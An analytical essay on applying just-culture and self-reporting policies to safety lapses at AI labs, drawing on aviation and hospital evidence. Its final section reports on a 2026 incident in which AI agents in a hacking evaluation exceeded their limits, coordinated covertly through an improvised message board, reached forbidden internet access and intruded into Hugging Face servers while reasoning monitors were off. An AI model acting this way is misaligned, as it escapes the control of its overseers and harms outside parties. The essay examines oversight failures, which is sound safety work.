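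Self-reporting appeals to public regulators mainly because it saves them the cost of investigating people who confess. An AI lab has a more urgent reason to want reports. If engineer B says on Monday that a model went into use untested, the lab can test it on Tuesday. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, with the example of a company that reports a toxic spill early enough to limit the damage.

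### Conscience, shame and reputation

The engineer in this model cares only about gains and penalties. Real engineers may also run a tedious evaluation because they think it matters, or report a lapse because hiding it troubles them. A lab that audits only 5% of evaluations may therefore still get some honest reports, though mainly from the engineers it has least reason to worry about.

Shame discourages people from reporting their lapses. Vijayan (2025), in *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents. Twelve said that people used their organisation's reporting system only for serious incidents. They feared blame and losing their jobs, but also looking clumsy, and they disliked the paperwork and new rules that tended to follow a report. One interviewee described a colleague who had taken HIV samples out of liquid nitrogen many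 times and once did so without the required goggles. The vials burst and some drops went into the colleague's eyes, but the colleague still needed a lot of persuasion to report it and get medical help.

The sample was small and came from Vijayan's own contacts, so it can't show how common such fears are. But the fears are easy to add to the model. Suppose an engineer loses 1 unit to embarrassment if others learn of the lapse, however they learn. With a penalty of 1.5, an engineer who reports loses 2.5 units in all, while one who stays silent loses an average of 20% × 11 = 2.2, so the engineer stays silent. The lab would have to lower the penalty to 1.2 or less. It can do so because the embarrassment now provides most of the deterrence against the skip. If the embarrassment exceeds 2.5 units, even full immunity will not persuade a purely self-interested engineer to report.

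An inquiry can frighten people even if it ends without a penalty. The Dutch prosecution that halved incident reports came after a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Moxon reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal that the court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them.

People also report because they hope something will improve. Naviair's investigators contact the reporter when a report arrives and again when they finish their analysis, and controllers attend safety briefings twice a year. One supervisor told Vijayan that it took two or three years for a team to stop seeing reports as negative. A lab that receives few reports in the first month after announcing an amnesty should not conclude that there was nothing to report.

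### Immunity for deliberate lapses

The three engineers would fare differently under the aviation schemes.

| Scheme | A forgot | B took the team's usual shortcut | C ignored a warning and falsified the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Penalty waived | Probably no waiver | No waiver |
| Airline review committee | Accepted, perhaps with training | Excluded as intentional | Excluded, and the report can be used against C |
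| Alaska Airlines' own scheme | No discipline | Discipline possible | Discipline possible |
| Danish law | Immune | Probably immune | Probably not immune |

B's position is the least certain. The phrase "inadvertent and not deliberate" seems to rule B out of NASA's scheme, but AOPA's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a guide from an American pilots' association, cites a 1982 court decision and takes the phrase to mean "not reckless", which would give B a better chance. B would also be safer in Denmark, where the law denies protection for gross negligence but not for every deliberate breach.

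The usual American exclusion makes sense as far as deterrence is concerned. A lab loses very little deterrence by promising immunity to A, who was not weighing penalties. B was weighing them, at least roughly, and might do so again. Immunity for B would let anyone on the team skip an evaluation and avoid a penalty by sending a short confession.

But a lab that copied the exclusion would lose many of the reports it most needs. An evaluation can take days and is often the last task before a deadline, so people have strong reasons to skip it deliberately. Aviation probably loses reports to the exclusion too. At the airline Marx described, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of the rules.

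An exclusion for deliberate acts also encourages people to lie about their motives. B can get immunity by claiming to have forgotten the test, and no one can disprove that from the logs. The lab would then send out more reminders, even though B skipped the test because the deadline left no time for it.

The model supports a middle course, in which the lab responds to deliberate lapses that engineers report but keeps the response small and predictable. The response need not look like punishment. If B has to run the missing evaluation, B loses the unit of effort saved by skipping it. A coaching session takes more of B's time and brings the total loss to slightly more than 1 unit. B then gains nothing by skipping, and with audits at 20% still does better by reporting than by staying silent. This would not be enough if B kept a bonus for meeting the deadline, so the lab would have to withhold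 the bonus until B completed the evaluation.

C is a harder case. If the lab promises C the same treatment, it may have to keep trusting someone who falsified a safety record. If it promises nothing, C will probably stay silent while colleagues go on using an untested model. The lab could offer C a lighter penalty but keep the option of removing C from safety work. Denmark makes a similar distinction. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an employer may retrain a controller after a report, or even withdraw their certificate, but only to keep flying safe, never as a penalty. That distinction may not reassure a controller who loses a certificate.

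### Anonymity in a small team

NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because so many other people who fly in the United States could have written it. At an AI lab, one engineer may be in charge of a model's evaluation, so a report that somebody skipped it identifies that engineer even without a name. If five people could have been responsible, colleagues would have a one-in-five chance of guessing who it was, and could probably do better by remembering who was on duty.

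Reports are harder to trace to an engineer if the lab publishes them in batches after several months, or if an outside body combines reports from several companies. Both are good ways to share lessons, but they are too slow when people are already using a model that nobody tested. To fix that, the lab has to know which model it is, and that usually reveals who should have tested it.

Confidentiality is more realistic than anonymity. At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators know who wrote each report and can ask questions, but they tell management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence. An AI lab could give the same role to a small safety team that has no say in pay or promotion. That team could order an evaluation without explaining how it learned that one was missing,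 although people in a small group might guess who reported it.

The lab therefore also needs rules about what managers may do once they know or suspect who reported. Under the airline programme, an employer can discipline someone only using information it obtained independently of the report. This protection could easily become meaningless at an AI lab, where a manager who hears which model to look at can find the missing test in the logs within minutes and call the logs independent evidence. To prevent this, the lab would have to bar managers from using the results of any search prompted by a self-report, while letting them act on what routine audits find. It would also need to record when each audit was scheduled, so that an engineer who suspects a manager of acting on the report can check whether the audit was scheduled before the report was made.

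## What hospitals found when they adopted just culture

Aviation's reporting schemes protect people who file a report. Hospitals that adopt just culture promise more, because the policy is meant to govern how managers respond to every lapse, reported or not. Researchers have checked whether hospitals changed their practice, whether staff noticed, and whether reporting or safety improved. The results are mostly disappointing, although few of the studies could have detected a success.

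### Promises and written policies

In 2007 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, asked hospitals whether they had introduced just culture. Of the 118 that replied, 70% said they had done so at least in part, and 59% said throughout the hospital. The agency then tested whether hospitals' policies and decisions matched such claims. *Gap Assessment of Hospitals’ Adoption of the Just Culture Principles* (Barger, Marella and Charney, 2011) reports the results for ten hospitals that volunteered.

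In each of ten hospitals, the patient safety officer read a sample of policies, incident investigations and personnel decisions, then answered 13 yes-or-no questions worth up to 22 points in total. David Marx's company designed the questions, so a high score meant that a hospital followed his version of just culture. One hospital scored 20, and six scored below 5. Together they earned 62 of a possible 220 points.

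| What the safety officer looked for | Hospitals answering yes |
|---|---|
| No discipline for human error unless the person had also been reckless | 8 of 10 |
| Consistent discipline for reckless choices | 6 of 10 |
| Discipline that consistently depends on the person's choices, whatever the harm | 3 of 10 |
| Managers who consistently console people after a human error and examine the system | 3 of 10 |
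| Managers who consistently coach people for at-risk behaviour and examine what encouraged it | 2 of 10 |
| Written definitions of human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour | 1 of 10 |

Most of these hospitals had stopped punishing honest mistakes, the least controversial part of just culture, but far fewer had adopted the parts that matter most for harmless lapses. Only two would reliably have coached Engineer B, who took the team's usual shortcut, and at seven the response might have depended on whether the shortcut hurt anyone.

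Between 10 and 15 leaders at each hospital also rated 20 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They tended to agree that managers discipline people who intentionally endanger safety, whether or not harm occurs, with an average rating of 1.16. But the safety officers who had read the files found no consistent discipline for reckless choices at four of the ten hospitals.

Two of the statements separate harmless mistakes from harmful ones, which studies of just culture rarely do. Leaders gave an average rating of 0.83 to the statement that employees will report their own mistakes when a patient was harmed, and only 0.31 to the statement about mistakes that could have harmed a patient but did not. These are leaders' impressions, not counts of reports, but they fit the nurse's account of putting back the wrong intravenous fluid and moving on. The same leaders gave one of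 their highest ratings, 1.26, to the statement that their hospital looks into close calls, though a hospital can only look into those it hears about.

Ten volunteer hospitals cannot represent a whole state, and Marx's company stood to gain from finding gaps because it also helped hospitals adopt just culture. But the volunteers were probably keener on the idea than most hospitals. Many of the hospitals that considered taking part told the agency they might have overstated their progress.

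For *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* (2023), Tasker, Jones and Brake interviewed 13 doctors, 5 medical students and 2 managers at an NHS trust in the English Midlands. Only three of them, both managers and one senior doctor, had heard the term "just culture", and those three disagreed about what it meant. Two senior doctors who led incident investigations had never heard of it.

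Yet the researchers saw much of what just culture recommends when they sat in on five meetings that reviewed incidents and deaths. Staff left out the names of the people involved and looked for causes in the organisation. The chair usually opened trust-level meetings by explaining that the aim was to understand what happened and not to assign blame.

Junior doctors had little chance to find this out, because nobody below consultant rank attended the trust-level meetings the researchers observed. Several feared that an investigation would treat them unfairly. Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor convicted of manslaughter in 2015 after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. Some felt most exposed in the first weeks of a new post, before colleagues knew them. The study covered one trust, included no nurses and relied on volunteers, so it can't show how common these fears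 are. But it shows that a fair procedure may do little to reassure people who have never seen it used.

The largest attempt is under way at the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health service for military veterans. After a trial at one site in 2016, it started a safety programme at 18 hospital facilities in 2019, then added 67 in 2021 and 54 in 2022. The programme combines just culture with leadership coaching and other changes borrowed from industries with few accidents. *Establishing a Just Culture* describes focus groups with 16 of the 37 local programme leaders whom the researchers invited.

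Their most common complaint was about training, which came up 30 times. They mentioned inconsistency between senior leaders and middle managers 28 times and resistance from middle managers 22 times. One said of the managers at their site, "As soon as someone makes an error, they go straight to suspend them". Others said managers who kept blaming people faced no consequences. The focus groups had no comparison group and did not measure safety. According to the article, which gives no figures, the 2016 trial improved reporting and patient safety.

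### Whether staff still expect blame

If just culture works as its supporters hope, staff should become less afraid of what will happen to them after a mistake. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, has a questionnaire that measures this fear. As AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016) explains, the original version asked hospital staff to respond to three statements:

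- Staff feel that their mistakes are held against them.
- When someone reports an event, it feels as if the person is being written up, not the problem.
- Staff worry that their mistakes are kept in their personnel file.

AHRQ counts disagreement as a positive answer and averages the results across hospitals.

| Results | Questionnaire | Positive answers about the response to error |
|---|---|---|
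| 2007 | Original | About 42% |
| 2016 | Original | 45% |
| 2018 | Original | 47% |
| 2024 | Revised | 64% |

The 2016 figure was the lowest of the 12 aspects of safety culture that the questionnaire covered. The 2007 and 2018 figures come from Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018), by the management consultant Mark Graban, who read the 2007 figure off a published chart. He thought the change over the decade was too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

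Most of the jump to 64% since 2018 probably comes from a change in AHRQ's questions. In 2019 AHRQ released a new version of the survey with 40 items instead of 42 and ten composite measures instead of twelve. The part on mistakes now covers whether staff receive fair treatment and support and whether the hospital emphasises learning, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. A nurse might well say that the hospital tries to learn from errors and still worry about what is in her personnel file. The old score rose by about 5 points in 11 years, and at that pace another 17 points would have taken 37 years.

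*Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) reports the 2024 results, which are still the latest and cover 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. AHRQ planned to collect the next round in June 2026, according to *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), a notice from HASC, a Californian hospital association. Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* warns that the results do not represent all US hospitals. The averages can show that fear of blame remained common, but not how just culture affected it, because they combine hospitals that have adopted just culture with hospitals that have not.

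The University of North Carolina Medical Center had a more encouraging experience. In 2006, it joined nine other hospitals in a year-long course with Marx's company. Celeste Mayer, the hospital's patient safety officer, told AHRQ that it did not approve a new disciplinary policy until 2008. The delay alarmed her because managers had already begun to hear about the change.

The new policy required managers to use a decision tree and record how they applied it, and new managers had to take training. Employee relations specialists joined any case approaching dismissal. In 2008, only 39% of answers to AHRQ's three statements were positive. The score then made its biggest rise in the hospital's history of using the survey by the next survey in 2009, and it kept improving after that.

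The timing suggests that the binding policy did more than the earlier announcements. But Mayer had no control group, and AHRQ invited her to speak because her hospital had done well. She didn't say whether scores had risen at the other nine hospitals.

Results also depend heavily on the questions asked. Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture*, gave 212 nurses at a hospital in Qatar the Just Culture Assessment Tool, a 27-item questionnaire. About 75% of answers were positive, whereas an earlier study of nurses in Qatar had found only 23% positive on non-punitive response to errors. The questionnaire also covers topics such as how easy the reporting software is to use, which a nurse can rate highly while still expecting to be blamed for errors. On the items about fair treatment, 53% of answers were positive.

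Logroño and colleagues also told the nurses that "events" included both near misses and accidents. That made the questions clearer, but the answers don't show whether nurses expected gentler treatment when no patient was harmed.

### Edwards's comparison of 270 hospitals

*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) is the most direct attempt to find out whether hospitals with just culture are safer. The study combined a survey of US hospitals with AHRQ's data on staff attitudes and the government's published quality ratings. Edwards approached 457 hospitals, and 270 answered. Of these, 211 said they had adopted just culture, which left 59 for comparison. More than half of the respondents believed that just culture had done some good.

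Edwards found no more correlations between just culture and public measures of safety than chance would produce. A 2018 Physician's Weekly article by a retired surgeon gives the fullest account of his other findings. Edwards also found that clinical peer review, in which doctors examine the quality of one another's work, was no more effective at hospitals that had adopted just culture than at those that had not. Peer review was somewhat better at 33 hospitals whose respondents rated the impact of just culture as strongly positive. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because respondents who think well of their hospital may rate both peer review and just culture generously.

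Edwards's finding on self-reports is especially relevant to an AI lab. Self-reports were among the three main sources of cases for peer review at only 25 of the 270 hospitals (9%), and these hospitals were no more likely than others to have adopted just culture. The other hospitals may still have received many self-reports, if other sources supplied even more cases. But supporters of just culture promise above all that people will report their own mistakes, and Edwards found no sign of this effect at these hospitals.

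He concluded that, without proof that it works, hospital leaders "should be cautious about the Just Culture model". His evidence justifies that caution, but it doesn't prove that just culture fails. He compared hospitals at a single point in time and did not control which ones adopted it. If hospitals with a history of accidents were more likely to adopt it, their poor records would have hidden some of the benefit.

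The comparison could also have missed a moderate effect. Even with complete data, comparing 211 hospitals with 59 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread between hospitals. A difference that size would be large for a change in how managers treat staff.

The label "adopted" makes detection harder still. Suppose that just culture, properly practised, improves a safety measure by half a standard deviation, but that only one in ten hospitals claiming to have adopted it really practises it. In Pennsylvania, one in ten scored well. The average difference between adopters and the rest would then shrink to

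1/10 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a researcher would need about 6,300 hospitals in each of two groups, a total roughly twice the number of hospitals in the United States.

Edwards partly tested this explanation by asking respondents how much impact just culture had had. Hospitals that reported a greater impact did no better on the public measures either, which counts against the idea that the keenest adopters improved but the other hospitals' results obscured their gains. But the respondents could have misjudged the impact. Edwards noted that managers rate their hospital's response to error about 20% higher than other staff do.

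The published ratings also mostly measure harm and the quality of care. If a hospital began to respond sensibly to harmless lapses, its ratings would not change until the new approach had prevented some injuries, and perhaps not even then if such injuries were rare.

### Training and reporting

Other researchers have followed the same staff before and after training, which avoids having to decide which hospitals have really adopted just culture. Of these studies, *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* has the best comparison. It is a controlled study of a general patient safety course for residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. Residents at the hospital filed 19 reports in the eight months before the course began and 44 in the eight months afterwards, and reporting stayed at that level for another eight months.

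In a questionnaire, residents who took the course also said they had filed more reports, while the control group's answers did not change. However, the course does not seem to have persuaded many more residents to report, because the number who had filed any report did not rise significantly. Reports also increased among residents at the hospital who had not taken the course. They may have learned from colleagues who had, or something else at the hospital may have encouraged everyone to report. Even after the increase, residents averaged only 0.32 reports each in eight months, or about one every two years.

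Training specifically in just culture has produced larger improvements, but in studies with weaker designs. In *From blame to learning* (2026), Badran, Khalifa and colleagues gave 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital eight training sessions over a month. The head nurses learned to tell human error from at-risk and reckless behaviour, filled in mock incident reports and practised giving feedback without blame. Four hundred staff nurses answered questionnaires before and after the training. Their average score for staying silent about problems fell from 31.8 to 19.7 on a scale from 9 to 45. Their rating of how often they reported errors rose from 1.45 to 2.30, where 1 means "never" and 3 means "always".

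Those changes are remarkably large given that the nurses' managers, not the nurses, took the month of classes. The study had no control group, and it relied on what nurses said about their reporting instead of counting the reports they filed. Nurses may have guessed which answers were welcome, since their managers had just learned that silence is dangerous. The published tables also contain mistakes, and one table accounts for only 50 of the 70 head nurses. The programme may well have helped, but the study can't show by how much.

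The same training can also have very different results at different hospitals. *The Association Between Organizational Culture and the Ability to Benefit* (2019) surveyed 172 staff at two US hospitals, using the Just Culture Assessment Tool before a training session and six weeks after it. The share of answers that pointed to a problem fell by 62% at one hospital and by 0.02% at the other. The hospital that barely improved was more hierarchical and started with more problems, so it had more room to improve. The paper recommends addressing an organisation's wider culture before paying for such training. That advice is plausible, but two hospitals can differ in many ways besides hierarchy, and the study had no control because both hospitals received the training.

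People do not necessarily report more once they feel safer. *A Safety Evaluation of the Impact of Maternity-Orientated Human Factors Training* followed staff in a single maternity unit who took a course on teamwork and communication. Afterwards they felt that reporting brought less individual blame and were more willing to question people in authority, but they did not report more events. Fear may not have been their main obstacle, since filing a report also takes time, which staff on a busy ward may not have.

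*Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of nurses' experiences of reporting, cites a study in which nurses who had received training were almost three times as likely to submit reports as those who had not. Conscientious nurses may have been more likely both to take the training and to report. The review also cites a study in which 81% of nurses who had taken a safety course saw value in reporting their errors whatever happened to the patient. This is one of the few results that directly concern harmless errors, but it measures nurses' beliefs, not their behavior, and the Pennsylvania leaders suspected that the two differed.

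### What the reviews add

Reviews of this literature seem to conflict. *Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) reviewed 23 studies and linked just culture practices to more incident reports, fewer adverse events and lower costs, a far more favourable result than Edwards's. It also found that studies defined just culture inconsistently and had no standard way to measure it.

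Part of the difference may come from which hospitals publish. A hospital whose reports doubled can publish that success, but one whose programme faded away usually doesn't write about it. Kumah (2025), in *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, for example, points to hospitals that saw large increases in reporting and credited strong leadership and training, but presents no new data. The evidence for many of the best-known successes, including Mersey Care's, comes from comparing one organisation with its own past.

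Much of the other work is about how to introduce just culture and largely assumes its benefits. Murray, Lee and Larson (2023), in *Requirements for implementing a 'just culture' within healthcare organisations*, found only 16 articles to review on how to introduce it. *The Barriers and Enhancers to Trust in a Just Culture* (2022), a systematic review, lists conditions that help staff trust that they can report errors safely, including a close relationship with an immediate supervisor, open information about how the hospital handles errors, and a reporting system within the department. Less experienced staff were more afraid of shame and blame, as the junior doctors in the Midlands were. The review does not estimate how much each factor matters.

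The most recent review, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026), found 44 quantitative studies from January 2021 to July 2026 on how hospitals treat staff after an incident. Forty measured the distress or recovery of the staff involved. Only five measured any other outcome related to safety, one looked at disclosure, and none followed staff over time to see whether better treatment led them to report more incidents or near misses.

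In general, staff felt less distress and had fewer problems at work where their employers were supportive and did not punish them for errors. Most of the studies collected data only once and relied on self-reports, so distressed staff may have judged their employers more harshly. The review also covered only studies of staff affected by an incident, which would exclude much research on reporting in general. Still, it suggests that the best evidence for just culture concerns staff welfare. An employer might reasonably adopt just culture for that reason alone, though better staff welfare is a different benefit from the promised reduction in accidents.

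### Why report counts are hard to read

Several of these studies treat a rise in reports as a success. A rise can equally mean that staff are making more errors, and a hospital usually cannot tell from the count which has happened.

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, studied drug errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected nursing units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors. Investigators counted errors partly from patients' charts and partly from what staff told them, so the count depended on how freely staff talked.

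To test this explanation, Edmondson sent an assistant to observe the units and interview the staff. The assistant did not know the units' error counts or leadership scores. The units the assistant found more open about mistakes generally had more errors on record. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably revealing more of their errors rather than making more. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but the study shows that a raw count can mislead badly, since a hospital that rewarded managers for low numbers would have rewarded those whose staff kept quiet about errors.

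The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose staff on a ward make 100 errors a month and report 10% of them. If reports then rise to 16, staff may be making 160 errors and still reporting 10%, or they may be making the same 100 errors and reporting 16%. Both numbers could also have changed.

| | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
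| Before | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After: safer and more open | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| After: more dangerous, no more open | 160 | 10% | 16 |

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. If reports drop from 10 to 6, the ward may have cut its errors from 100 to 60, or it may still be making 100 while staff report only 6% of them.

The residents who filed 44 reports instead of 19 after a safety course probably became more willing to report, since they are unlikely to have more than doubled their errors so soon after the training. Separating events by severity also helps, because staff can seldom hide a death or a serious injury. If reports of harmless errors double while serious injuries stay level, staff have probably become more open. If both double, the hospital should worry that care may have become less safe. None of the training studies described here breaks reports down by severity, although a hospital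 that records the severity of each event could easily do so.

The surest remedy is to count the errors independently. This takes effort in hospitals, where outsiders might have to read a sample of patients' charts, and many errors never appear in a chart. An AI lab could more easily count the lapses that its computers record. Suppose logs show 40 skipped evaluations in one quarter, of which engineers reported 10, and 30 in the next, of which they reported 15. Reports rose by half, but the lab can see that engineers skipped fewer evaluations and that the share they reported doubled from 25% to 50%. The logs may not show a dismissed alert or a careless test, and the lab would be no better able to count those than a hospital would.

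### Failed, untried or unmeasured

After two decades of just culture, hospitals have little evidence that it has helped. The three main possible explanations are that the idea is wrong, that hospitals adopted it in name only, and that researchers lack the means to detect its effect.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Just culture does not work | Edwards found no link with public safety measures, and maternity staff who felt less blame reported no more events | The North Carolina hospital's score rose most after its disciplinary policy changed |
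| Hospitals adopted it in name only | Six of ten Pennsylvania hospitals scored below 5 out of 22, and some veterans' hospitals still suspend people for errors | Hospitals that claimed a greater impact did no better on public safety measures |
| The measures cannot detect its effect | Report counts are ambiguous, and Edwards had only 59 hospitals for comparison | AHRQ's original statements asked staff directly about blame, and the answers barely changed |

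Poor measurement is a good explanation for the lack of evidence on patient safety, but not for the persistence of fear, because a simple survey can measure whether staff worry about their personnel files. About half of US hospital staff still told AHRQ that they had this worry more than a decade after Marx's primer. Adoption in name only better explains that result, since staff had little reason to feel safer if their managers behaved as before.

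Sometimes the new procedure may have become another way to punish people. *Restorative Just Culture* describes staff "being just cultured", meaning that managers put them through a decision tree that typically ends in a warning or suspension. A reader of Lean Blog described an employer whose personnel department called in anyone named in two or more incident reports for a disciplinary investigation. That is a single anonymous comment, but it shows how easily one department can break a promise made by another.

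This explanation should give supporters of just culture little comfort. When doctors test a drug, their results normally include the patients who stopped taking it, because a treatment that few people can keep up will help few people. An AI lab deciding whether to adopt just culture should likewise allow for the chance that its managers won't carry it out. If the policy would prevent 20 lapses a year when managers follow it and none otherwise, and there is a one-in-four chance that they will, the lab should expect it to prevent 5 a year.

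These studies also don't support punishing people based on outcomes. The 59 hospitals in Edwards's survey that had not adopted just culture did no better on safety than the 211 that had, and nobody recorded how those 59 disciplined their staff.

The Veterans Health Administration's staggered start could provide better evidence. From 2019 until the second group joined in 2021, 18 facilities were in the programme and 121 that would join later were not. Researchers could compare how the two groups changed over those years, using chart reviews to count errors and direct questions about blame to measure fear. The pandemic disrupted both groups, so it would distort this comparison less than one hospital's before-and-after figures. However, the first 18 might have improved more anyway if they were already the keenest. The comparison would also measure the effect of the whole programme, not of culture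 alone.

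## Lapses and missed warnings at AI labs

Hospitals survey their staff about blame and count the incidents that staff report. AI labs publish almost nothing comparable, so outsiders usually learn of a lapse only if the lab admits it or somebody investigates an accident. The fullest public record comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. For about six weeks, different groups of staff noticed AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) breaking the limits set for them, and the agents then broke into another company. Before the break-in, nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of any harm to outsiders.

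### What OpenAI's staff noticed

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents together show what staff had noticed and when.

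| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden access to the internet | Not published |
| 27 June | Responders, after an alert from a monitoring tool | Agents in a hacking evaluation probing OpenAI's research network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
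| 5 July | Incident responders, after a shared software service failed | Signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security staff, after another alert | Unusual account activity | Began stopping evaluations, and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

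In the response on 5 July, staff rebuilt the compromised service and told its developer about the flaw they had found. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or realise that the agents communicating with each other were cooperating against the rules. A team had seen the board about 40 days earlier, and the on-call responders had traced agents to it eight days before the response.

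Each sighting was easier to dismiss on its own. On 27 June, the responders could put the strange behaviour down to the test, since the agents had been told to hack something. They might have thought differently if they had known that in May a team had seen agents in ordinary training runs use a message board to leave each other requests for missing files. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told them.

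OpenAI still did not know about its own part in the intrusion after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should" have. "Should" implies that somebody fell short of a standard, but OpenAI does not say what the standard was.

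### Pressure to release on time

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) bases this account on messages its reporters saw. The employees also told the paper that no extra security measures followed. The AI critic Gary Marcus reproduces that passage in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

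Yang (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese-language summary of the article, adds that current employees and outside security researchers considered the exchange typical. Some researchers had found ways to read OpenAI's internal messages and source code, and said the company at first gave their reports little attention. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took every report seriously, had channels for raising concerns and acted at once on the flaws researchers reported.

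The messages are good evidence that the employees gave the warning and that executives answered with a deadline, but much weaker evidence that the deadline caused the intrusion. Nothing published shows that the on-call staff knew of the emails or let the evaluation continue because they felt hurried.

Marcus responded that OpenAI should replace its management. He wrote after the harm, but the executives' reply would have been just as good or bad if the agents had never reached Hugging Face, because the employees were describing a gap in monitoring that already existed and that executives could have checked at the time. OpenAI later confirmed that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning had not been running on the evaluations in the incident. If the emails were about that gap, an executive could have confirmed it just by asking whether the monitors were on.

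In David Marx's terms, putting the schedule ahead of a specific warning looks like at-risk behaviour at the least. Calling it reckless would require evidence that the executives recognised a substantial risk and disregarded it, but the published part of their reply concerns only timing. They may have thought the gap was minor. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, and it believed the test environment was sealed.

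### The decision of 27 June

To judge the on-call staff fairly, a reviewer should start with only the records up to 27 June. By then, a monitoring tool had detected something scanning machines on the research network. Responders had traced the scan to an evaluation in which OpenAI asks models to exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. They also knew that the agents were using an improvised message board and had found a way to move through the network.

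There was a reasonable case for letting the evaluation run. A hacking test is likely to set off alarms meant for hackers, and a lab that stopped at every alarm could never finish such a test. The file contains no sign that anything outside OpenAI had been touched.

There were also reasons to stop. The agents were supposed to work separately and attack only the software in their assigned tasks, which did not include OpenAI's own network. A pause is also easier to undo than a break-in.

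How strong each case is depends on what the staff could reasonably have believed about the risk. Let *p* be the chance that the agents go on to do serious damage, *q* the share of that damage a pause would prevent, *L* the size of the damage and *c* the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the damage would be 500 times as bad as a pause, and a pause would prevent half of it. Pausing then makes sense if the chance of damage is above 0.4%. A responder who honestly put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would let the test run, and one who put it at 1 in 100 would stop it. Anyone who has read about Hugging Face will find 1 in 100 the more natural estimate, as one would expect from hindsight bias.

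The value of *q* is also doubtful. In early July, staff took the affected service offline and blocked the known weaknesses. But agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. A pause on 27 June might have achieved no more unless somebody had used it to investigate why the agents were cooperating. OpenAI says the agents that set up a new message board in July had been trained while the first board existed. Acting on what the team saw in May might therefore have done more good than stopping one evaluation a month later.

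The decision may not have been a safety lapse. OpenAI has not published any rule in force on 27 June that required staff to stop the evaluation. If no such rule existed, the on-call staff made a judgment call that was probably wrong, and any lapse was committed by whoever had left them without a rule.

OpenAI could run the substitution test as an experiment. It could remove the names and dates from the June file, change some details, and mix it with a dozen alerts from other hacking tests that came to nothing. Experienced responders from other companies would then say which tests they would have stopped. If nine out of ten would have let the June test run, OpenAI would have little reason to single out the people who did. The experiment would be imperfect because the case is famous and some responders would recognise it, and because security staff across the industry may share the bad habit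 of expecting odd behaviour from hacking tests.

Based on the published facts, letting the evaluation continue looks defensible, or at worst like an honest misjudgment. Leaders still did not have the responders' findings eight days later, which is harder to excuse. But the responders may have sent a clear report that nobody read, so it is too early to blame them for that failure.

### What remains unpublished

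OpenAI says that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but it doesn't say who received the advice or who had the power to stop the run. If a research manager made the final decision, a reviewer should ask about that manager too.

Other missing facts could make the verdict harsher or more lenient. The staff had some reason to expect a trivial alert if, say, similar tests had set off 200 alerts that spring and all had proved trivial, but much less if no one had seen agents communicate in an evaluation before. A reviewer would also want to know what the May team wrote down, whom it told, and whether anyone had warned the on-call staff not to delay the release. OpenAI has not published any of the responders' reasoning.

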